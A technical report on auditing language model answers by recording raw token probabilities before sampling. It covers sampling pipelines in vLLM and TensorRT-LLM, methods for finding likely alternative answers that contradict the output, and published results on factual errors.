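# Auditing language model outputs with token probabilities recorded before sampling

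## How a model chooses a token and where its probabilities can be recorded

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is often a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate piece of code picks one and adds it to the text. The reader sees only the chosen tokens. The server soon discards the probabilities unless someone has requested a copy.

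An audit of token probabilities starts from that copy. The auditor records the probabilities as the model computed them, before any randomness settings change them, and then searches the record for likely tokens that would have led to a claim at odds with the one the model wrote. For example, a model might answer "No" to a factual question when the record gives "Yes" a probability of 0.32. The auditor could not learn this from the answer alone. The cause is harder to determine, since the number may come from a gap in the model's knowledge, a lie, or a badly worded question.

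The practice has no settled name or standard protocol. Researchers who study hallucination (fluent but false statements), lie detection and the auditing of commercial models have each built parts of it. The programmers who write inference software, which runs a trained model for its users, decide what can be recorded. Two programs, or two versions of the same program, can return different probabilities for the same model, prompt and output because they copy them at different points in the computation.

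### From scores to probabilities

Suppose a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with alcohol, and the model is about to write the first token of its answer. A real vocabulary can hold 100,000 tokens, but to keep the arithmetic short, this example uses four entries: No, Yes, Maybe, and Other, which stands for everything else.

The last layer of the model produces one score per token. These scores are the logits. They can be negative, they do not add up to anything in particular, and a higher one means a more probable token. Say they come out as 2.0 for No, 1.5 for Yes, 0.5 for Maybe and −1.0 for Other. A function with the name softmax turns them into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. For token *i* with logit *z*,

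$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The four exponentials are about 7.39, 4.48, 1.65 and 0.37, and their sum is 13.89. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of roughly 0.53 for No, 0.32 for Yes, 0.12 for Maybe and 0.03 for Other.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four logits leaves them unchanged. The logit for No is 0.5 higher than the logit for Yes, so No is *e*^0.5, or about 1.65, times as probable as Yes, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

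Most software returns the natural logarithm of the probability, called the logprob. Here the logprobs are −0.63, −1.13, −2.13 and −3.63. A logprob of 0 means certainty, and a probability of zero becomes minus infinity. Logarithms are useful because a computer might round a very small probability to zero but can still store its logarithm, and because the logprob of a passage is the sum of the logprobs of its tokens.

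These four probabilities, before any sampling settings change them, are the raw distribution for one position in one text. Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, write this distribution as *P*(*v* | *x*₁…*x*ₜ₋₁), the probability of token *v* given all the tokens before it. Changing a word of the question may therefore change all four probabilities.

### What happens between the logits and the draw

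The simplest method is to draw a token at random from the raw distribution, but most users change something first. vLLM, an open-source inference program, documents its sampling code as a numbered sequence of steps, which makes a convenient guide.

The program first applies any bans. A request can restrict the output to a list of allowed tokens or exclude certain words, and the program sets the logits of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity. It then applies any logit bias, a number that the user adds to the logit of a chosen token to make it more or less likely. Next, penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to stop the model from repeating itself. NVIDIA's *API Reference* for TensorRT-LLM, its inference program, distinguishes a presence penalty, which is the same however often the token has appeared, from a frequency penalty, which depends on the count.

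All of these can change which token ranks first. If the system's instructions already contain the word No, and the penalty for repetition counts those instructions as well as the answer, a deduction of 0.6 lowers No from 2.0 to 1.4. Yes then leads with 1.5, although the model's computation put No first. Custom code can also reorder tokens. The toy example in NVIDIA's *Sampling*, a guide to writing such code, squares every logit, which would turn Other's −1.0 into 1.0 and lift it above Maybe, whose 0.5 would become 0.25.

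Under greedy decoding the program now takes the token with the highest logit and stops. Users ask for this by setting the temperature to zero. Otherwise the program divides every logit by the temperature, *T*, before it applies softmax:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between logits, which makes the most likely token more probable, while a temperature above 1 narrows the gaps. At *T* = 0.5 the logits in the example double to 4, 3, 1 and −2, and the probabilities become 0.70 for No, 0.26 for Yes, 0.035 for Maybe and 0.002 for Other. Temperature never changes the order of the tokens.

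Truncation then discards the less probable tokens. Top-k keeps the *k* most probable tokens, which are No and Yes when *k* = 2. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Min-p, which vLLM applies just before top-k and top-p, discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most probable token's.

Tan and colleagues propose a rule that has no parameter for the user to set. Their threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token. In the example's raw distribution, this sum is about 0.40. Yes, at 0.32, is below this threshold, so the rule would keep only No, even at temperature 1.

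The surviving probabilities no longer add up to 1, so the program renormalises them by dividing each by their sum. With *T* = 0.5 and top-p at 0.9, both No and Yes survive, because No's probability is only 0.70 and adding Yes's 0.26 brings the total to 0.96. Dividing by 0.96 gives 0.73 for No and 0.27 for Yes. With top-p at 0.7, No reaches the threshold by itself, so its probability becomes 1. The result is the processed distribution. The program randomly draws a token from it, and that token is the emitted token.

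| Distribution | No | Yes | Maybe | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of these steps is a convention that varies between programs. vLLM applies temperature before top-k and top-p, as its older engine did, and Tan and colleagues also compute their threshold after temperature. A program that truncates first gets a different result from the same settings. With the earlier settings of *T* = 0.5 and top-p 0.7, applying temperature first rules out Yes. If the program truncates first, it uses the raw probabilities, where No has only 0.53, so it has to keep Yes as well to reach 0.7. Temperature then gives No a probability of 0.73 and Yes 0.27.

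### The same token in two records

The capture point is the place in this pipeline where the software copies the probabilities. In the first example, the program outputs Yes, with *T* = 0.5 and top-p 0.9.

An auditor with the raw record sees that the emitted token, Yes, ranked second with a probability of 0.32, behind No with 0.53. The user therefore read the less probable answer as the model's answer. The processed record has the same order but a wider gap, with 0.27 for Yes and 0.73 for No. An auditor who mistook these for the model's own probabilities would conclude that No was nearly three times as likely as Yes, when the raw ratio was 1.65.

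At top-p 0.7 the program cannot emit Yes. If a log lists those settings but contains a Yes, then the listed settings are wrong, some other step intervened, or the logits shifted slightly between runs. A shift is plausible because the probability of No exceeds the threshold by only 0.004.

Suppose the program emits No, as it usually will. The raw record has No at 0.53 and Yes at 0.32. On a question about drug safety, an auditor would want to investigate an alternative that strong. The processed record at top-p 0.9 still contains Yes, at 0.27. At top-p 0.7, it has No with probability 1, a logprob of exactly 0, and every other token with a logprob of minus infinity. This apparent certainty comes entirely from the top-p setting, and an auditor who had only this record would find nothing to investigate.

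An auditor who knows the temperature *T* can undo its effect on a processed record. The difference between two logprobs at temperature *T* is the raw difference divided by *T*, so multiplying by *T* gives the raw difference. If the record covers the whole vocabulary, renormalising then restores the full raw distribution. For example, when *T* is 0.5, raising 0.70, 0.26, 0.035 and 0.002 to the power 0.5 and dividing each result by their sum gives about 0.53, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.03. Truncation can't be fully undone. From truncated probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the auditor can recover the raw ratio of No to Yes, about 1.65, but not how much probability Maybe and Other had. If only one token remains, with probability 1, the auditor can't recover any of the raw probabilities. Biases and penalties can be reversed only by someone who knows exactly which ones were applied, and an outsider often doesn't.

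An audit that looks for alternative tokens should record probabilities at the raw capture point, along with the sampling settings, which are needed to explain how the emitted token was chosen. With greedy decoding and no bans, biases or penalties, the emitted token must be the most probable one in the raw record. If it isn't, something between the logits and the text changed the output, and the auditor should find out what before drawing conclusions about the model.

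### Capture points in vLLM and TensorRT-LLM

vLLM's user guide lists four modes for the record: raw logprobs, processed logprobs, raw logits and processed logits. The raw modes copy the values before any ban, bias, penalty or temperature applies. The processed modes copy them after all of those, top-k and top-p included. Raw logprobs are the default, and the guide warns that the returned numbers therefore do not match the probabilities used in sampling. For an auditor this is the right default.

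According to a comment in the current engine's code, vLLM's previous engine, V0, computed logprobs from the logits it used for sampling, after applying penalties and temperature. In the example, at temperature 0.5 with no truncation, a V0 server would have reported 0.26 for Yes, whereas a current server in its default mode reports 0.32. vLLM has retired V0, but logs from it may survive, and anyone comparing them with newer logs could mistake the change of engine for a change in the model.

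The processed option exists largely because of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Support returning final logprobs* (22quinn, 2025) proposed the current definition of the processed modes because such training may need the final values, after temperature, top-k and top-p have all been applied. vLLM's maintainers merged the change in August 2025.

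Many training methods compare a token's probability under the updated model with its probability when the program drew it. In the example, if the program drew Yes at *T* = 0.5 and top-p 0.9, its probability at the draw was 0.27. If the updated model gives Yes 0.30 under the same settings, the ratio is 0.30 / 0.27, or about 1.1, which correctly shows an increase. Dividing by the raw probability of 0.32 instead gives about 0.94, an apparent decrease. These methods therefore need the probability recorded after the settings are applied, while an auditor needs the one recorded before, which shows what the model computed.

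A thread on vLLM's forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, illustrates how easily the two get mixed up. The developers of prime-rl, a program for reinforcement learning, had long patched vLLM to export logprobs right after temperature. When they moved to version 0.10.2, which had its own processed logprobs, their training results got worse, and they suspected the sampler. A respondent pointed out that the upgrade had implicitly changed what "processed" meant, since the values now came after top-k and top-p as well. Although the developers worked with these values every day, they had to run an experiment to find out whether this change was the cause. They moved the capture point back to just after temperature and got the same poor results. The fault turned out to be in how their own trainer loaded saved models.

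When every request in a batch uses greedy decoding, vLLM skips temperature and truncation, so its processed modes record only the effects of bans, biases and penalties. At temperature zero, the processed record therefore still shows No at 0.53 and Yes at 0.32, the same as the raw record, rather than giving the top token a probability of 1.

What does the record contain, physically? For each position, vLLM stores the emitted token and a requested number of the most probable tokens, and for each of these its logprob, its rank in the vocabulary and its text. The emitted token always gets an entry, even when it ranks too low for the list. None of the fields identifies the mode, which the operator sets with a flag on the server. An outsider who receives such a record can still test for it, because a check follows from the definitions: send the same prompt twice at different temperatures and compare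 the first position. Raw numbers stay put, apart from small numerical noise, and processed ones move. (Two greedy requests would not do, for the reason just given.)

The length of the list matters as much as the mode. If an auditor requests only the most probable token and the program emits No, the record contains only No, and Yes is missing just as it was under top-p 0.7. vLLM can return logprobs for the entire vocabulary, but with 100,000 tokens and four bytes per number, a 1,000-token answer takes up 400 megabytes. Newer versions of vLLM also let an auditor name up to 128 specific tokens in a request and get their logprobs whatever their rank. This works if the auditor knows in advance to watch Yes and No, but it doesn't help find tokens the auditor didn't anticipate.

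When a record includes only the top few tokens, logprobs are better to keep than logits. Converting logits to probabilities requires the sum of the exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary, which can't be calculated from the top five alone. Those five logits give the ratios between the tokens' probabilities, but don't show whether the tokens together hold 99% of the probability or 40%. Logprobs already include the sum, so they can be converted directly to probabilities.

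TensorRT-LLM has a similar option. According to Mintlify's *SamplingParams*, a guide to the program hosted outside NVIDIA's site, its logprob mode is either raw, the default, or processed, meaning after temperature, top-k and top-p. The mode is set per request rather than on the server, so whoever sends the request can choose it. The guide describes the raw values as log probabilities in one place and as logits in another. An auditor can check which they are by looking for positive values, which are common among top logits but impossible for log probabilities. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* also describes switches that return the logits themselves, for both the prompt and the generated text. An auditor who has all the logits for a position can apply softmax to them without relying on anyone's definition of "raw".

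These ways of recording probabilities work only if the auditor runs the software or can persuade the operator to set them up. A company that sells access to its model may return only a few of the probabilities, or none.

Someone who has the model can also record the probabilities afterwards, using teacher forcing. They give the model the question and the finished answer together and read off the probability it assigns to each token, without generating anything. vLLM supports this through prompt logprobs. These take extra computation because vLLM recomputes the whole prompt even when part of it is cached, and the first token gets no value because nothing comes before it. The auditor needs the same weights and the exact sequence of tokens, including any hidden instructions that the operator placed before the user's question. If those instructions are left out, the auditor gets an accurate raw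 distribution for a different text.

### One position on one path

The text of an answer shows the result of one draw. Asking the same question many times and counting the answers shows more. At temperature 0.5, Yes would turn up in about a quarter of the answers, so a dozen attempts would probably reveal it. Other, at 0.0017, would take about 570 attempts on average. At top-p 0.7, Yes would never appear, because the settings exclude it from every draw. The raw record has all four numbers after a single run. Its main advantage is that it can show an alternative that the deployed system would never output.

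The recorded probabilities also show how likely the emitted token was. Two users may read the same "Yes" when one model gave it a probability of 0.97 and the other gave it 0.32 and happened to sample it.

But each recorded distribution covers only one position, given the text before it. Once the program has drawn "No", every later distribution depends on that token. The record for the second token contains the likely next tokens after "No", and the record for the third also depends on which second token was drawn. At each position, the auditor can see the likely alternatives to the chosen token, but not the text that would have followed them. If the program had drawn "Yes", the model would have computed a different series of distributions, which don't exist unless someone goes back and generates them.

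The 0.32 is the probability that the next token is Yes, which differs from the probability that the model's complete answer would tell the user that the combination is safe. An answer that begins with Yes might continue "Yes, there is a risk". Some answers that begin with Maybe or Other also call the drug safe, and the 0.32 doesn't include their probability. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, and for an answer that starts with Yes the record contains only the first factor.

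## How to find a likely alternative that the output contradicts

Most of the alternatives in a record of raw probabilities are harmless. The model could have written "film" for "movie", and the reader would have learned the same thing. An auditor is looking for the few likely tokens that would have led to a claim the output rules out. One way to find them has six steps:

1. At each position, record the emitted token with its raw probability and rank, and about ten of the most probable alternatives.
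2. Pick the positions where an alternative holds substantial probability, say 5% or more.
3. Group the tokens that begin different wordings of the same answer, and add up their probabilities.
4. Continue each alternative until it makes a complete claim.
5. Judge whether that claim can be true together with the one in the output.
6. Report the probability of the contradicting claims beside the probability of the claim that the model wrote.

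This sequence combines published techniques, most of which researchers built for other purposes. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) describes the method closest to the full sequence. It flags false statements in generated biographies by swapping likely alternatives into the text and labeling the results. But it reads the text only as far as the swapped word, so it has no equivalent of the fourth step.

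The first step can go wrong when the emitted token ranks below the top ten, because it then needs its own entry in the list. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) describes a version of Fadeeva and colleagues' method that doesn't add one. When the emitted token is missing, this version compares the alternatives with the first token in the list, so it may measure agreement with a word that isn't in the output. vLLM's records avoid this problem because they always include the emitted token.

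### Choosing positions

Berry (2026), in *LLMbench*, describes a browser tool that displays the record for each position. The tool puts two models' answers to the same prompt side by side and colours every token whose probability is below roughly 70%. Clicking on a token opens a panel with its probability, bars for the top alternatives, and the entropy at that position. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

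$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A distribution with an entropy of *H* bits is as uncertain as a draw among 2^*H* equally likely tokens. Berry asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o about a work by Italo Calvino. At position 26, Gemini's panel showed an entropy of 2.315 bits, equivalent to a draw among about five tokens, and a probability of 11.76% for the chosen token. GPT-4o's panel showed an entropy of 1.567 bits at the same position and a probability of 49.27% for its chosen token.

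A button labelled "Forks" jumps to the positions where the chosen token had a probability below 70%. There were 174 of these, about a quarter of the tokens in the two answers, and the reader has to work out which ones matter. When someone switches on the probability view, the tool sends the prompt to the model again. The probabilities therefore come from a second run, and an auditor should check that its text matches the text from the first.

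High entropy is a poor guide to the positions that matter, because often only the wording is uncertain. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long chain of reasoning that ended in the correct answer, 588. Selecting by entropy gave ten positions, six of them in the last part of the chain, where all the sampled continuations reached 588 anyway. The paper's own method, which looks for shifts in the expected answer, selected ten positions that were all in the first 26% of the chain, where the model was still setting up a calculation, making a mistake in it and correcting it.

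For a factual question, the most useful position is usually the commitment step, where the model writes the first token of its answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", this is the position of "Paris". Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, located the commitment step by hand in 500 full-sentence answers from a model with 9 billion parameters. Average entropy peaked there, but the position with the highest entropy was the commitment step in only 20% of individual answers, and within one token of it in 32%. An auditor will probably do better to look at the alternatives where each name, number, date or verdict begins than to search for the position with the highest entropy.

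The 5% threshold works for claims like these, which have few plausible alternatives. It fails where many continuations are acceptable, because they share a total probability of 1. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested a small model on sentences about what a computer is and is not. "Airplane" is a good ending for the negative sentence, but its probability was only 0.0055 because roughly 50 other tokens were also plausible. In the positive sentence, its probability was about 0.00003. The model clearly distinguished the two sentences, but an auditor using a 5% threshold would have missed this because both probabilities fall below it.

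### Adding up the tokens that begin one answer

A model's vocabulary usually has several tokens that can begin the same answer. "Paris", "paris" and "Paris" with a space in front are three separate tokens, and "Saint" and "St" can begin the same name. The record lists these tokens as separate alternatives. An auditor who doesn't group them can mistake another spelling of the written answer for a contradiction, or dismiss a strong alternative because its probability is split among several tokens.

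Yeom and colleagues define a sum that fixes this, which this report calls concept mass. For an answer *c* at position *t*,

$$P_{\text{mass}}(t;c) = \sum_{v \in S_c} P(v \mid Q, y_{<t})$$

Here *Q* is the question, *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the text written so far, and *S*₍c₎ is the set of tokens that can begin some wording of *c*.

In their main example the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, which has several accepted names. The probabilities at the commitment step were:

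| First token | Probability |
|---|---|
| Saint | 0.244 |
| C | 0.131 |
| St | 0.115 |
| Minor forms of the right answer | 0.011 |
| **Right answer in all** | **0.501** |
| Mos (as in Moscow) | 0.312 |
| Everything else | 0.187 |

Greedy decoding chose Mos because it was the most probable single token, at 0.312. But the right answer's tokens had a combined probability of 0.501, so the wrong answer would have reached only 0.499 even if every other token in the vocabulary had counted toward it.

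The result depends on which tokens go into the set. Yeom and colleagues started from the accepted answers in two question datasets, typically 5 to 20 per question. They made six variants of each answer, with different capitalisation and with or without a leading space, and kept the first token of every variant. They left out versions in full capitals because a single capital letter can begin too many unrelated answers. The same objection applies to the "C" in the cathedral example. Without it, the right answer would have a probability of 0.370, still higher than that of "Mos".

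They also prove a limit on the error. Suppose the model first settles on an answer, in the statistical sense, and then on a token. Concept mass differs from the probability of the answer by at most

$$(1-\gamma_c) + (K-1)\,\epsilon$$

where γ₍c₎ is the chance that answer *c*, when the model gives it, begins with a token in the set. The second term covers tokens that belong to other answers: *K* is the number of possible answers, and ε is the largest chance that any of the others begins with a token in the set. A missing wording makes concept mass too low, and a token shared with another answer makes it too high.

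An auditor rarely has a list of correct answers, so Yeom and colleagues suggest clustering the most probable tokens by meaning. The other option is to generate a continuation for each token first and then group the finished claims. This takes more computation, but it shows what an incomplete token such as "C" was going to be.

### Three ways the favoured answer can lose

The simplest case is an unlikely draw, as when the program emitted Yes in the painkiller example. This is easy to see in the record because the emitted token has rank 2.

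In the cathedral example, the emitted token has rank 1, so the auditor can see the problem only by adding up the probabilities of the alternatives. The right answer's probability was split over several tokens, so each ranked below the emitted token.

A wrong answer can also begin with the same token as the right one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes Adam Levine, "Adam" is correct, so the first position shows no sign of the error. The auditor has to look for "Smith" among the alternatives at the second position. Some answers diverge even later. Yeom and colleagues give the example of George Washington Carver, the agricultural scientist, written where the answer was George Washington. In errors of this kind, entropy at the second token was only 0.05 to 0.10 in the two largest instruction-tuned models they tested, so the second position also shows little sign of the error,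 and the useful alternatives are at the third or later.

Wrong answers that share a first token can also make that token more probable than the first token of the right answer. Suppose "Adam" has a probability of 0.40, divided equally between two wrong answers, and "John" has 0.35 and nearly always leads to the right one. The right answer is then the most probable complete answer, but the model is more likely to start with "Adam".

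Greedy decoding rules out an unlikely draw, unless a ban, penalty or bias has reordered the tokens. It doesn't rule out the other two causes, because it compares single tokens at one position. It doesn't add up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings, or account for which answer a shared token leads to. Yeom and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so unlikely draws can't explain their finding that 16% to 47% of instruction-tuned models' wrong answers came with a concept mass of at least 0.2 on the right answer.

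Even when the right answer has a concept mass of 0.2, a single wrong token can be more probable than all the right answer's tokens together. In that case, greedy decoding has written the more probable answer, and the right answer is a strong runner-up. This is the usual pattern in large instruction-tuned models. In errors where Qwen2.5-72B Instruct began with a wrong token despite a concept mass of at least 0.2 on the right answer, the wrong token typically had 1.65 times the right answer's entire mass. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction tuning, the two were about equal.

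Grouping tokens therefore corrects few answers in the large tuned models. When Yeom and colleagues chose the most probable group of tokens instead of the most probable token, they corrected 6.7% of such errors in the 72-billion-parameter base model and 1.8% in its instruction-tuned version. An auditor still needs the groups to measure the runner-up's probability properly.

### Continuing an alternative by sampling

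An alternative token only begins a claim, and the finished claim may still agree with the written answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) shows how common such agreement can be. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the researchers forced models to begin with each of their 20 most probable first tokens in turn. With the base version of Gemma4-31B, the share of correct answers fell from 70% for the first-ranked token to 55% for the twentieth. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opening, but the others led to correct answers almost as often, so most of them led to the same answer.

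The direct way to find out where an alternative leads is to write it into the text and let the model continue. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) did this for whole answers. GPT-3.5 first answered a question with greedy decoding. At every position in the answer, the researchers took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5%, attached each one to the text before it, and sampled 30 continuations. Gemini Flash extracted the final answer from each continuation. The researchers weighted these answers by the probabilities of the tokens and continuations that produced them. This gave an outcome distribution for every position, meaning the probability of each final answer given the text up to that point.

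One question asked the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, led the outcome distribution until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. The distribution then collapsed onto the wrong answer, although "Robin" was among the likely alternatives at that position. By the end of the text the model gave Mia Sara a probability of almost 100%, so an auditor who checked only the final answer would have seen no sign of a problem.

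A physics question shows a fork that is easy to spot in the record. The model wrote an acceleration of 9.8 m/s², and the correct option was 8.9. At the first digit, 9 had a probability of 54% and 8 had 29%. Other forks are much harder to see. In an arithmetic problem, the choice between an opening parenthesis and the word "by" changed the most likely final answer from $3,528 to $504. Neither token makes a claim, and no comparison of the two would have flagged them. (Both answers were wrong, as it happens.)

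The study covered seven tasks with 30 questions each. A statistical test for sudden changes found at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, in 43% of answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and in none of the answers to a simple coin-flipping puzzle. A token's own probability hardly predicted whether it was a fork, and many of the clearest forks had high probabilities, so LLMbench's 70% filter would miss them.

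The test for sudden changes follows the text that the model wrote. A second analysis in the paper measures whether sampling a different token would have changed the outcome, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. By that measure, an answer to the coin puzzle had on average only a 20% chance of reaching the end without sampling a token that would greatly change the outcome. The two measures had almost no correlation across the study, so an auditor who finds no sudden change in the text can't conclude that other tokens would have led to a similar outcome.

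This took about a million tokens per answer, or $2 at GPT-3.5's price. An auditor who has already chosen a position needs far fewer tokens. Sampling 30 continuations of 200 tokens for each of three alternatives takes 18,000 tokens.

Telling a genuine fork from sampling noise takes enough continuations per branch. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) collected 200 per branch for 100 multiple-choice questions, using two models with 8 billion parameters each. Most small movements in the outcome distribution were sampling noise, and genuine forks were sparse. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of continuations. If half of all continuations end in a given answer, an estimate from 30 of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, and an estimate from 200 has one of about 3.5.

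The same study combines results from neighbouring positions, which cuts the cost to an eighth with a small increase in error. But at the largest forks, which are the positions an audit is for, the combined estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones, and sampling only every 16 tokens effectively missed the forks altogether. It therefore seems better for an auditor to save money by choosing fewer positions and sampling each one properly.

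### Predicting or scoring the alternatives

Sampling might be unnecessary if the model's internal state already contains information about where the text is heading. Zur, Geiger and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2 3B in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025). They estimated outcome distributions by sampling, as in the Forking Paths study. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum, to predict the distribution at each token from the model's hidden activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another.

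The probe's error was 0.11, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction. Always predicting the most common answer gave an error of 0.85. The researchers also trained a probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, given the same text, and its error was 0.19. Gemma's activations could reflect only what was in the text, so the text accounts for most of the success. The first probe's lower error suggests that Llama's activations contain additional information about its own alternatives.

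The experiment used ten algebra questions, and the probe's test tokens came from the same questions as its training tokens. Outcome distributions often stay the same for long stretches, so a test token may closely resemble its neighbours in the training set. It is unclear whether a probe would work on new questions. A probe also needs sampled outcomes for training and access to the model's activations, which few outside auditors have.

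Teacher forcing is cheaper when the auditor already knows which answers to compare. Ding (2026), in *JET*, scores complete answers this way, with no temperature or truncation. For a question *x* and a candidate answer *c* with *m* tokens, the likelihood is:

$$L_c = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(y_{c,t} \mid x, y_{c,<t})$$

Dividing each candidate's likelihood by the sum of all the candidates' likelihoods gives its relative share. In Ding's example, likelihoods of 0.06 and 0.02 become shares of 0.75 and 0.25. The scores are evidence of which answer is right. With Qwen3.5-27B, the highest-scoring candidate was correct for 85% of the 14,042 questions in MMLU.

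The two answers together account for only 0.08 of the probability, so a share of 0.75 is easy to misread as strong support. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) points out that the options' probabilities add up to at most one, and that the remainder belongs to any other text the model might write. An auditor should therefore report the likelihoods as well as the shares.

The shares also change with the list of candidates. If the auditor adds a rewording of the second answer, also with a likelihood of 0.02, the first answer's share drops from 0.75 to 0.60. Longer answers tend to score lower, because each extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number no greater than 1. Ding's method does not correct for length or add up the likelihoods of different phrasings. For a fair comparison, the candidates should differ only in the disputed point, such as "It is safe with alcohol" and "It is unsafe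 with alcohol".

Teacher forcing scores only the answers it is given, so it can't find new ones. It makes sense to first sample a few continuations from each alternative, identify the claims in them, and then use teacher forcing to score matched versions of those claims.

### Judging the contradiction

Fadeeva and colleagues automate the judgement with a natural language inference model, a smaller model that classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. Suppose the output contains "She studied painting", with these invented probabilities at the last word: painting 0.40, art 0.10, acting 0.15, sculpture 0.05 and "at" 0.30. "Art" makes roughly the same claim as "painting", while "acting" and "sculpture" compete with it. "At" would have begun a claim about where she studied, which has no bearing on whether "painting" is true.

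Their score, Claim Conditioned Probability, ignores the neutral alternatives:

$$\text{CCP} = \frac{\text{probability of entailing words}}{\text{probability of entailing and contradicting words}}$$

The written word counts as entailing itself. Here the score is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71, while the plain probability of "painting" is 0.40. To measure doubt about a whole claim, the method multiplies the scores of the claim's words and subtracts the product from 1. Function words such as "the" get a score of 1.

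Removing the harmless alternatives helps the method separate false claims from true ones. On 100 claims that human annotators had checked, it ranked a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one 78% of the time, compared with 67% for plain token probabilities. Accuracy was slightly lower with five alternatives than with ten, and using more than eight brought no gain. The inference model worked best when it saw the words of the claim up to the swapped word. Showing it only the swapped word reduced accuracy a little, and showing it the whole preceding sentence reduced accuracy more.

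*Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaces the inference model with word statistics. In one example, a model has written "and $1," and is likely to continue with either "699" or "499". A few tokens later, after "$1,699 with", it could write either "an" or "the". Only the two prices contradict each other. The method tells these cases apart by looking up which tokens most often appear directly before or after each candidate on Wikipedia. Two prices share many neighbours because one can replace the other, so the method treats a large overlap as a sign of contradiction. If one candidate is the beginning of the other, the method treats them as compatible, since the model could add the rest at the next step. The final score is high only when the probability is spread across conflicting candidates.

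This method runs at least eight times as fast as the methods that use an inference model. It was also more precise among the claims it flagged most strongly, at 78% compared with 69% for Claim Conditioned Probability. But both methods compare words at one position, so neither would catch a fork like the parenthesis in the arithmetic problem. The auditor has to compare the finished claims to catch that kind of fork.

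### Reporting the result

Return to the painkiller, and suppose that the model answered "No" and went on to call the combination with alcohol unsafe. The auditor samples 30 continuations from each first token above 5% and sorts them by what they tell the user. The counts here are invented:

| First token | Raw probability | Unsafe | Safe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.53 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
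| Yes | 0.32 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Maybe | 0.12 | 18 | 6 | 6 |

Each claim's total is the sum of every token's probability multiplied by the fraction of that token's continuations that make the claim. The written claim, that the combination is unsafe, gets 0.53 + 0.32 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 0.6, or about 0.67. The contradicting claim gets 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.28. The remaining 0.05 belongs to continuations without a verdict and to Other, which the auditor didn't examine.

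Sampling error comes only from the continuations, because the token probabilities are known exactly. The variance formula in *Forking Fast* gives a standard error of about 0.025 for the 0.28. A report should include this standard error, the two probabilities, the number of continuations, and the emitted token's rank. If the program had drawn "Yes" and called the combination safe, the same table would give 0.28 for the written claim and 0.67 for its contradiction.

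## What audits show about factual errors

When a model gets a fact wrong, the right answer may be a close second in the recorded raw probabilities, or it may have almost no probability. An auditor can catch the error by looking at the alternatives only in the first case, so the record's usefulness depends on how often the right answer is a close second.

The most direct count comes from Yeom and colleagues, who measured concept mass, the summed probability of the tokens that can begin the right answer, in 18 open models from the Qwen and Llama families. The models had 0.8 to 72 billion parameters and came in nine pairs, each with a base model and an instruction-tuned version. Every model answered 3,000 questions from two public sets, TriviaQA, which has quiz questions, and NQ-Open, which has questions people typed into Google. The answers were one to three tokens long, and greedy decoding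 chose every token. An answer counted as wrong if it contained none of the accepted answers. They called an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2 at the commitment step.

### How often the right answer was a runner-up

These are the results for six of the nine instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Commitment failures with a wrong first token |
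|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 (2.9%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 667 (32%) | 128 (6.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 (6.0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 (3.3%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 657 (33%) | 178 (8.8%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 (10.2%) |

All percentages are shares of the model's wrong answers. Larger models made fewer errors, but more of those errors were commitment failures, even in absolute numbers. Errors in which the right answer had little probability fell by about half between the smallest and largest Qwen models, from 2,298 to 1,131. (The largest Qwen model is from an older generation than the others, so size isn't the only difference.)

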